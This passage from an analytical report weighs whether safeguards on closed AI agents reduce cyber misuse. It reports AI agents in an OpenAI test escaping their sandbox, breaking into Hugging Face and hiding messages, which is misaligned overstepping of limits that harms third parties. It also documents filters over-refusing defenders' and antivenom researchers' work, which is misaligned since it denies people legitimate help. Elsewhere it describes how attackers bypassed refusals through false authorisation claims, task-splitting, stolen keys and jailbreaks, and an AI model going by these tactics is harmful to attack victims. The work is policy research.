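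OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused the hacker's prohibited requests and that, after further attempts, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concludes that controls on the American services probably made them less useful to the hacker and led the hacker to choose the most permissive model.

The case is consistent with the argument that blocked misusers switch models, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's ban caused the switch, because the hacker had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their services in China, and the hacker reached them through a third-party relay, while DeepSeek was available directly. The hacker had also built an earlier tool around DeepSeek, which picked out newly announced security flaws worth exploiting. The surviving Claude Code history contains only connection checks and an installation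 request, with no sign that Claude refused anything. Unit 42 gives no date for OpenAI's ban, which may have come before or after the hacker settled on DeepSeek.

The switch to DeepSeek, if it was one, gained the hacker little. DeepSeek chose its own targets and tried to break into them, but it fully compromised none. The hacker did better by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 attributes DeepSeek's failures to how the targets were configured and thinks that less carefully configured systems would have been compromised. It is unclear whether a stronger model would have found another way into the same targets.

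The hacker also used DeepSeek through the developer's own servers, so the developer could have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. The hacker's alternative to a guarded American service was a less guarded Chinese one, which didn't require downloading any weights. If DeepSeek became as strict as OpenAI, the hacker could still use the same model through another host because its weights are published.

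*Keep going bro you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a clearer case of an attacker switching models. Talos collected records of prompts that attackers had left on their computers. One Spanish-speaking attacker had used the free scaffold OpenClaw to build an agent for breaking into small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The agent's model refused, and the attacker argued with it for a long time before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly and without refusing. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, with details of more than 1,300 users, and prepared to withdraw cryptocurrency.

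Talos names neither model, but the second was probably an altered open-weight one. For this attacker, the refusal cost some time and prevented nothing.

Few other attackers in Talos's collection had to switch. Most got what they wanted by saying they owned the target or had permission to test it. In the operation Talos calls Hephaestus, attackers divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole plan, and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused.

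Refusals did hinder some beginners. One model repeatedly asked a novice for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems, though sometimes the novice only had to repeat that the work was for a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Another attacker, who controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted to use them to flood websites with traffic, got a basic tool from a model before it began to object, and then had to argue for every repair. A late refusal may still prevent harm if the attacker can't program and depends on the model to keep the tool working, but a skilled attacker would finish the tool themselves.

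### Using other people's accounts and machines

Some attackers steal access to a model that someone else pays for, a practice known as LLMjacking, so they don't need to open an account or rent a processor. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators of an attacking agent mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it the agent's complete instructions. These told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, finding new victims, stealing databases and passwords, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

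The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses over the monitoring period. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed settings, so the total is not a count of attacks. According to Symantec, stolen access lets attackers charge their use to the victim, stay anonymous and avoid the provider's bans.

How much theft weakens a company's safeguards depends on what the attacker steals. An attacker with a stolen key to a commercial model avoids the identity checks, and any ban falls on the customer who lost the key. The refusals and classifiers still apply, which is presumably why the operators had wrapped their instructions in a jailbreak. An attacker who finds an open-weight model on a company's badly protected server may face few or no refusals, no monitoring and no bill. Theft also means that someone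 working alone doesn't have to buy hardware, at least until the owner notices the extra load.

Attackers have already used victims' money to fund large attacks. In October, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI programming service, and spent the customers' credit. Forlini reports that this affected 1.4% of OpenCode's users and that some lost as much as $1,700. On 1 December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* that victims had also paid for most of a ten-day campaign.

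Open-weight models may eventually make this kind of theft less attractive. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, criminals used to buy stolen keys, jailbreaks and purpose-built criminal models from one another, and could now make their own tools from GLM-5.2. Within days of the model's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

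### Why the cases can't simply be counted

| Attack | Models | How it came to light | After a refusal or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of September 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's monitoring | Unknown |
| Anthropic's cases from 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Anthropic's monitoring | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Servers the attackers left open | The groups talked the models round |
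| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, after trying others | The agent exposed the hacker's own files | Autonomous attacks ran on DeepSeek |
| Attacks on Telegram apps | A model that refused, then an uncensored one | Records the attacker left behind | The attacker switched and succeeded |
| Shopping sites, from September 2026 | Probably DeepSeek, run in Claude Code | Control panels the attacker left open | No refusal or ban reported |
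| Hijacked models | Any model the attackers could reach | Symantec's decoy | Theft avoids bans |

Claude appears more often in this table than any other model, but that is poor evidence that attackers prefer it. Anthropic can see what customers do on its servers, so it finds misuse and publicly reports some of it. Someone who runs a private copy of GLM-5.2 has "zero visibility to any provider or defender", Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios.

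If attackers who use closed agents are more likely to be discovered, they can make up most of the known cases even when most attackers use open-weight models. Suppose 300 attackers use closed agents and 700 use private copies of open-weight models. If companies catch and publicly describe 10% of the attackers on their services, and researchers happen to discover 1% of those with private copies, the public learns of 30 attackers who used closed agents and 7 who used open-weight models. Closed agents then account for more than 80% of the known cases, although only 30% of attackers used them.

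Companies also differ in how much they publish. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic analyses several campaigns in depth and OpenAI's reports do not, which makes Claude look more misused than ChatGPT even if both attract the same number of criminals. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. Martin adds that Anthropic gives no wider figures on how much misuse it detects. Counts of banned accounts, and how far each attacker got before the ban, would help outsiders estimate *b*, the share of attempts that the safeguards block. The published cases are not enough to estimate *b* because they leave out nearly everyone who was refused at once and gave up.

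The attacks that outside researchers uncover give a fairer comparison, since an open server exposes whichever model its owner uses. The four groups CrowdStrike reported mainly used Claude, while the hacker in Zhuhai and probably the one behind the September campaign relied on DeepSeek. Six attackers or groups are far too few to estimate market shares, but they show that not all serious attackers have abandoned closed agents. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026) gives the impression that they have, with a headline announcing a mass boycott of the three American products.

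This method has its own bias because it tends to find careless attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels and remarks that state-sponsored groups presumably know how to secure a dashboard. Careful attackers are also the most likely to want a private copy of a model and to be able to run it. Talos's collection overrepresents cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Codex, because it consists largely of records that these tools leave on a user's computer.

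The cases also provide little evidence about bans. The Telegram attacker switched after refusals, and the timing of the ban in the Zhuhai case is unknown, so *s*, the share of blocked misusers who switch, remains unmeasured for AI agents.

### Two readings of the same attacks

Attackers have kept using Claude when they could have used DeepSeek. One interpretation is that closed agents are worth the effort of getting past their safeguards, so withholding these agents would reduce the harm attackers do. Another is that getting past the safeguards takes very little effort, because anyone can do it by claiming to have permission. These interpretations concern different parts of the formula *b* × (1 − *s* × *r*), where *r* is a misuser's success on the open-weight agent relative to the closed one, though they are usually presented as opposing arguments. Successful attacks through Claude suggest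 that *b* is lower than it should be, and the attackers' preference for Claude suggests that *r* is below 1.

In a hypothetical case, safeguards block 30% of attempts to misuse a commercial agent, 90% of the blocked misusers switch to an open-weight agent, and those who switch do 60% as much harm as they would have done with the commercial one. The safeguards then prevent about 14% of the harm. If the company improved them until they blocked 90% of attempts, they would prevent about 41%. When safeguards on a popular agent let many attempts through, that can therefore be a reason to improve them instead of dropping them.

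The preference may not reflect the models' ability, though. An attacker may use Claude because a stolen key happens to work with it, or because they already use it for ordinary programming. If they can get past its refusals with one sentence, they may stop using Claude as soon as that becomes harder, as the Telegram attacker did.

Several factors help explain why attacks got past safeguards even though Claude Opus 4.7 refused consistently in SaferAI's tests. Some attackers used older or smaller models. Others pretended to be working for a client or split the work into harmless-looking pieces, tactics that a benchmark doesn't test if it simply sets the tasks. Published cases are also, by their nature, the ones where safeguards failed for long enough to produce a story. If enough people try, attacks can still succeed regularly against a model that refuses 95% of the time.

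Anthropic's newest models have a better record so far. In the period its 2026 report covers, the company found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation. FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which suggests that the safeguards partly explain this record. But the models were new, so attackers had little time to try them before the period ended in August, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

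At least one group wanted a newer Claude model enough to try to steal access to it. Riley describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing access keys for several model providers. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, every route the group tried failed. The group may have hoped to sell the access instead of using it, but buyers would also have had to think an unreleased closed model was worth more than the open-weight models they could download for free.

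## What safeguards cost defenders and other legitimate users

The user GPT-6 Astra refused could be the engineer who maintains the web server. That engineer loses time even if every criminal has already switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A safeguard's net value is the harm it prevents minus the losses it causes legitimate users. The more easily misusers can switch, the less harm the safeguard prevents, so smaller losses are enough to outweigh its benefit.

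### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark for building exploits. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that protect its commercial products, according to OpenAI (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

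The agents were not supposed to have internet access. On 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test. OpenAI's August technical report describes the break-in. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets when they processed it. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 server processes, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

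Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. It then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the log to commercial closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. After Hugging Face published more details, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

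The team turned to GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated about level with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 for hacking, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, GLM-5.2 helped decode the agents' disguised messages. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed. Decoding mattered because a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder has taken may leave some in use. Running the model privately also kept those credentials from outside companies.

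Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, but this compares AI with manual work. The company hasn't published a figure for the time it lost to the refusals. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* says the refusal delayed the response, which is plausible. The delay was probably the time spent trying closed models and setting up GLM-5.2. If no open-weight model had been good enough, the refusals might have delayed the response by days. Switching to an open-weight model limited the delay that Anthropic's safeguards caused this defender, but misusers can switch too, which can reduce the safeguards' benefit.

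The incident is also evidence that safeguards are useful. OpenAI concluded that the system-level protections on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

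### How often closed agents refuse legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, if evasive answers and answers too general to be useful are counted as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

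The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (making it harder to break into) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused none of the requests for help with logs, the task that failed at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face was submitting large amounts of live attack code to newer models with stronger protections, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

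The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, but only 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The refusal rate was 50% for requests that combined a claim of permission with a word such as "exploit", but judging from the other percentages, that figure seems to rest on only about ten requests.

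Many of the attackers in the previous section got help by claiming permission. They were using newer models, and an attacker can also keep rewording a claim until it works. But anyone can type such a claim, so it is weak evidence of authorisation whether the model helps or refuses.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on biology tasks, using 16 combinations of model and scaffold, with three runs per task. Experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task is to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One red-team task is to plan the production of an unnamed protein, which the agent can recognise as a toxin only by examining the attached file.

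The combinations refused 7% to 74% of routine task attempts and 1% to 62% of red-team task attempts. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model started on the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine attempts and the model itself declined only 4%. Combinations that refused more of one kind of task also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the stricter filters reacted more to biological language in general and were no better at detecting danger.

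The study's design makes the filters look worse than they would in ordinary use, because many routine tasks contained alarming words and the red-team tasks were written to avoid them. The filters might well block a careless misuser who names the toxin. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a developer could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, a misuser who knows which words to avoid is probably more dangerous than one who doesn't, and the filters seem to miss many carefully worded requests while blocking people who work on antivenom.

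False refusals matter more for agents than for chatbots because one refusal can end a long task. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of steps, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of being interrupted. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent working alone may fail.

Legitimate users also greatly outnumber misusers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from misusers, and that safeguards refuse 90% of misusers' requests and 12% of legitimate ones. They then refuse 90 requests from misusers and about 12,000 from legitimate users. The table shows what happens if some groups can switch to an open-weight agent. In each such group, 90% of refused users switch, and they do 90% as well as they would have on the closed agent. All the numbers are hypothetical.

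| Who can switch | Misuse prevented, in requests | Legitimate work lost, in requests | Legitimate requests lost for each misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 12,000 | 133 |
| Both groups | 17 | 2,280 | 133 |
| Only misusers | 17 | 12,000 | about 700 |
| Only legitimate users | 90 | 2,280 | 25 |

Preventing one attack may do far more good than interrupting 700 tasks does harm, so the last column isn't enough to judge whether the safeguard is worthwhile. It does show why it matters who can switch to an open-weight model. Hugging Face had the staff and machines to run GLM-5.2 itself. An organised criminal group may have them too, while a hospital may not, and that situation is close to the one in the third row.

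### Fewer restrictions for verified professionals

Developers can reduce these burdens by making filters more precise. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for more targeted refusals in biology, criticises both developers that refuse broad categories of questions and developers that let too much dangerous information through. Developers can also check who users are instead of inferring it from the wording of their requests.

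OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. The planned route for Astra is Daybreak Blue.

Customers outside these programmes get less help. AsiaOne reports in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) that when they ask Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, Anthropic passes the question to an older model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol has protections meant to block such work. Registration can therefore give a defender a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. In its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI doesn't say what Hugging Face had to prove or exactly which restrictions were lifted, so it is hard to tell how a small business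 or an independent researcher would fare.

A defender who hasn't joined an access programme before an attack may be unable to use the models it needs. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, to its programme only after the break-in. Joining earlier wouldn't have unlocked Anthropic's models, which were the ones that refused. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, objected that powerful models should go to all defenders, "not just a few selected ones".

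Even verified defenders may have to share sensitive data, and they can lose access. Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 required Anthropic to keep prompts and outputs for safety monitoring, according to the security vendor AISLE in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*. A defender may not want to submit a log that contains its own passwords. In June, after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable 5's protections against hacking, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

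Misusers will also try to get into these programmes. A stolen key to a verified account may let them use the agent with fewer safeguards than a key to an ordinary account would. The more a programme allows, the more closely the company has to watch the accounts it has approved.

Cisco Talos recommends that security teams prepare a backup for when AI models refuse their work. Talos' *The safety penalty* advises them to measure how often this happens. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) describes the options Talos suggests. A team can run a model on its own hardware or on rented machines and automatically send refused requests to it. Organisations in the same industry could also share a model, provided they agree beforehand who gets to use it during a large attack. This might help a hospital that can't afford its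 own.

### Whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued more broadly from the Hugging Face case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already do, and that the limits only made American companies less competitive. This is the switching argument with the burden on defenders added. It is strongest for work like decoding the log, which GLM-5.2 could do. It doesn't justify removing safeguards on abilities that open-weight models still lack, such as completing AISI's hardest cyber range.

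Delangue goes further and argues that open-weight models make defence easier overall. He told Forlini that attackers already use agents without restrictions, and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. A defender who relies on a closed model may find during an attack that it won't examine malicious code, or that the provider has flagged the account. According to The Next Web, he also says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His evidence is mainly the experience of his own company, which benefits when people use open models.

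Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't change its defences that fast. If so, giving both the same new model helps the gang first, even if the hospital could eventually use it just as well. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, which supports part of his argument because it means attackers can get a model that will help with hacking. But the test didn't measure how quickly either side puts a model to use, and the hospital example is only an illustration.

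Technology companies argued in an open letter supporting open-weight models that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded in July that the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would then need years to develop, make and distribute protection, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Better AI could speed up vaccine design without speeding up manufacturing and delivery much.

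Amodei's comparison with vaccines is good evidence that defence is slow, but it doesn't apply directly to hacking, where a company can sometimes repair its own servers within hours of finding a flaw. His claim about attackers is a prediction about future models, which he wants to settle by testing them before release. He also has a commercial interest because Anthropic sells closed models, though he denies wanting a ban on open ones.

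Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 can't settle the dispute, because attackers can download the same model and nobody knows how many of them it has helped. Hugging Face also had unusual expertise, and it was dealing with agents that were trying to get test answers. One of its employees told Forlini that whenever the agents made a destructive request to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result, a precaution a criminal might not have taken.

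The case is evidence that defenders need reliable access to a capable model, but it doesn't show that the model must have open weights. If Anthropic's models had accepted the work, Hugging Face could have used them, although it would have had to send its data outside the company.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing, across many organisations, how long defenders take to repair flaws with how long attackers take to exploit them, before and after the release of a strong open-weight model. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that users had not yet received. This suggests that even when a defender's agent writes a fix in an hour, it is little help during the weeks before people install it.

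The answer probably also depends on the task, because working out what an intruder did mostly helps the victim, while a finished exploit is immediately useful to an attacker. A company could let its agent decode malicious code that a customer supplies but still refuse to write new attacks. Some misuse would get through, as when the group linked to Midnight Blizzard had Claude alter its malware after it was detected. But this rule would have let Hugging Face analyse its log without helping every customer with exploits.

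## Evidence on what a delay of several months is worth

An AI company that refuses to write exploits keeps that ability from attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that this takes four to seven months for hacking. The safeguard prevents some harm if defenders use those months to repair the systems that attackers would have hit, but only postpones the harm if attackers simply start later.

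### Adaptation periods

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should plan around this delay instead of trying to permanently prevent dangerous AI from spreading. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls fast. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can track the most advanced models by watching a few enormous clusters, but to keep a fixed ability from everyone, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people and machines every year. Toner expects that to be invasive and ineffective.

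Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to work on reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, which is what safeguards on closed agents do, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

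A simple example shows when the delay prevents harm. Suppose a new hacking ability would let criminals do $10 million of damage a month until defenders finish repairing the flaws it exposes. Defenders get the ability and start repairs immediately. Criminals get it either at the same time or five months later.

| Time defenders need for repairs | Damage without the delay | Damage with the delay | Share prevented |
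|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $10 million | None | 100% |
| 3 months | $30 million | None | 100% |
| 10 months | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| 3 years | $360 million | $310 million | 14% |

The delay can save at most $50 million, the damage from five months of attacks. It saves that much even when repairs are slow, because criminals who start five months later have five fewer months of victims, unless they make up for lost time. But if someone is planning one particular attack and the repair isn't ready when the delay ends, the attack still happens five months later.

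The example also depends on defenders getting the stronger tool before attackers do, finding the weaknesses with it, and delivering fixes to users in time. Toner doesn't assume that they will manage this. She warns that critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

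In April 2026, Anthropic created an adaptation period by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It did so because this was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is strong evidence that defenders can find weaknesses when they have the better tool, but the total doesn't show how many were repaired.

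Repairs can follow quickly. Mozilla used an early version of the model to search its Firefox browser for vulnerabilities, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 from that first search. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Some of the 271 flaws give an attacker access to a user's computer only when combined with another flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes some that are sandbox escapes, which get past the barrier around the part of the browser that displays websites. An attacker must first break into that part with a different flaw. Sandbox escapes are still worth fixing, since a full attack usually needs one and fuzzing rarely finds them.

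Holley's optimism depends on the supply of undiscovered flaws running low, which hadn't happened by November. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a newer closed model had found 81 more. Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but Mythos Preview may also have missed some. The April repairs probably protect Firefox best against models about as good as Mythos Preview, which are likely to find many of the same flaws, and less well against stronger models.

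Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had a head start of less than five months. That was plenty for Mozilla, which has its own security engineers and can send updates straight to its users, but few organisations are so well placed.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

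Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and attack anyone who hasn't yet received the update. The time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users, called the patch gap, used to be fairly safe because few people had the expertise to work out an attack from a fix.

Anthropic tested how far Mythos Preview had changed this. The model built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It built another 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the first Windows demonstration took 31 minutes and the slowest of the 8 Windows exploits took 5.7 hours.

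Those results came from a restricted model. By autumn, Epoch AI could run a similar test with an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Epoch AI wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released browser, then gave it no more help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones concerned security.

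An attack succeeded if it produced a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page opened. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw, as well as the published fixes, to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. It apparently found this flaw itself, since it chose its own route. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. An open-weight model could therefore still find a serious flaw in Firefox six months after the April repairs, although this flaw may have been introduced after April.

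The $1,000 covers only repeating the attack. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A lone beginner would struggle to pay for that, but one skilled person could do the preparation and share it. Epoch AI spent about the same amount on Chrome, but GLM-5.3 never broke into it. Ament and colleagues don't consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

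Real attackers already work at this speed. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers used a flaw in the programming tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure and one in a tool called Marimo after less than 10 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which still leaves time for a 12-hour attack. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. These changes don't require AI, so developers could make them during an adaptation period even without access to the newest model.

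### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In 2026 defenders found two critical flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, well before any known attack. They then took ten weeks to release a fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit turns up one of the flaws, but PHP's developers don't agree on a fix |
| 11 August 2026 | The security company Calif reports both flaws |
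| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempted attack |
| 21 October | The PHP Foundation releases the patches |
| 28 October | An attacker first breaks into one of GreyNoise's decoy servers |

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that the fix had stalled because in 2024 nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and each possible repair risked breaking existing websites or add-ons. Reviews with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI changed the priorities. Calif reported the flaws with a working exploit, and OpenAI and two security companies also found them. OpenAI says frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*.

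The PHP Foundation gave the fix to large web hosts in advance and asked everyone involved to keep quiet. The secret began to leak in the final days before the patches. Rumours spread on social media, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and the Foundation accuses the security firm Chainguard of releasing software with the fix several hours early. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon's sensors recorded an attempt four days before the patches, so someone already had an exploit or was close to one.

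The expected mass break-ins did not follow. GreyNoise (2026), in *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, counted 209,276 attempts on decoy servers in the week after the release, but only two succeeded, both from one address. However, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign with targets in four countries.

By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because a week with few attacks could mean either that the repair worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes the outcome to the early distribution to large hosts, but also to luck, since these flaws were hard to exploit.

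Many servers will stay vulnerable, and a delay only postpones the danger for their owners. Cisco Talos estimates that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions too old to get one. InfoQ says that on the day of the release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP at all and how to tell if the fix had arrived.

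Safeguards on closed agents can explain only part of the ten quiet weeks, because the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was available for nearly eight of them. From then on, PHP was protected mainly by attackers not knowing where to look, though nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found these flaws without a hint. The web hosts would have been much safer if the developers had finished the repair before GLM-5.3 became available. They could have done so if they had settled the argument in 2024, or if someone had given them a working exploit in April.

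### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai created a much shorter adaptation period in August by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, it first shared the model with a small group of partners, much as Anthropic had done, and said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. One observer told them he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

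The stronger safeguards achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports the same conclusion. Its researchers described the Firefox work as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3, including Z.ai.

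Letting partners search for flaws was probably a better use of the two-week delay than adding refusals that anyone who downloads the model can remove. But two weeks is enough for only about two Firefox updates, and the PHP repair took five times as long. The delay could help a software company that was ready to act immediately, though it could do little for anyone who needed to test an update first or shut down a machine to install it.

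### Leaks during the wait

A safeguard delays only the misusers it blocks. In the example with $10 million of damage a month, suppose one attack in five gets past the closed agent's safeguards. Criminals then do $2 million of damage a month until the open-weight model arrives. If the repair takes three months, the damage totals $6 million instead of zero. Over five months, this safeguard prevents only as much damage as a perfect one would in four.

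A leak can also end the delay early. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak after two months and the company can't fix it, attackers gain the ability a month before the three-month repair is ready. A company that fixes the jailbreak within days loses much less time, which is one reason monitoring and quick responses matter during an adaptation period.

The release of Mythos Preview was less exposed to this problem because ordinary customers could not get an account. But Anthropic found that the Claude models it sold to the public could also turn patches into exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. Only the safeguards kept customers from using that ability, and attackers had repeatedly got past them by claiming to be authorised testers. Some attackers may therefore have had part of Mythos Preview's ability well before GLM-5.3 appeared.

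### Biology

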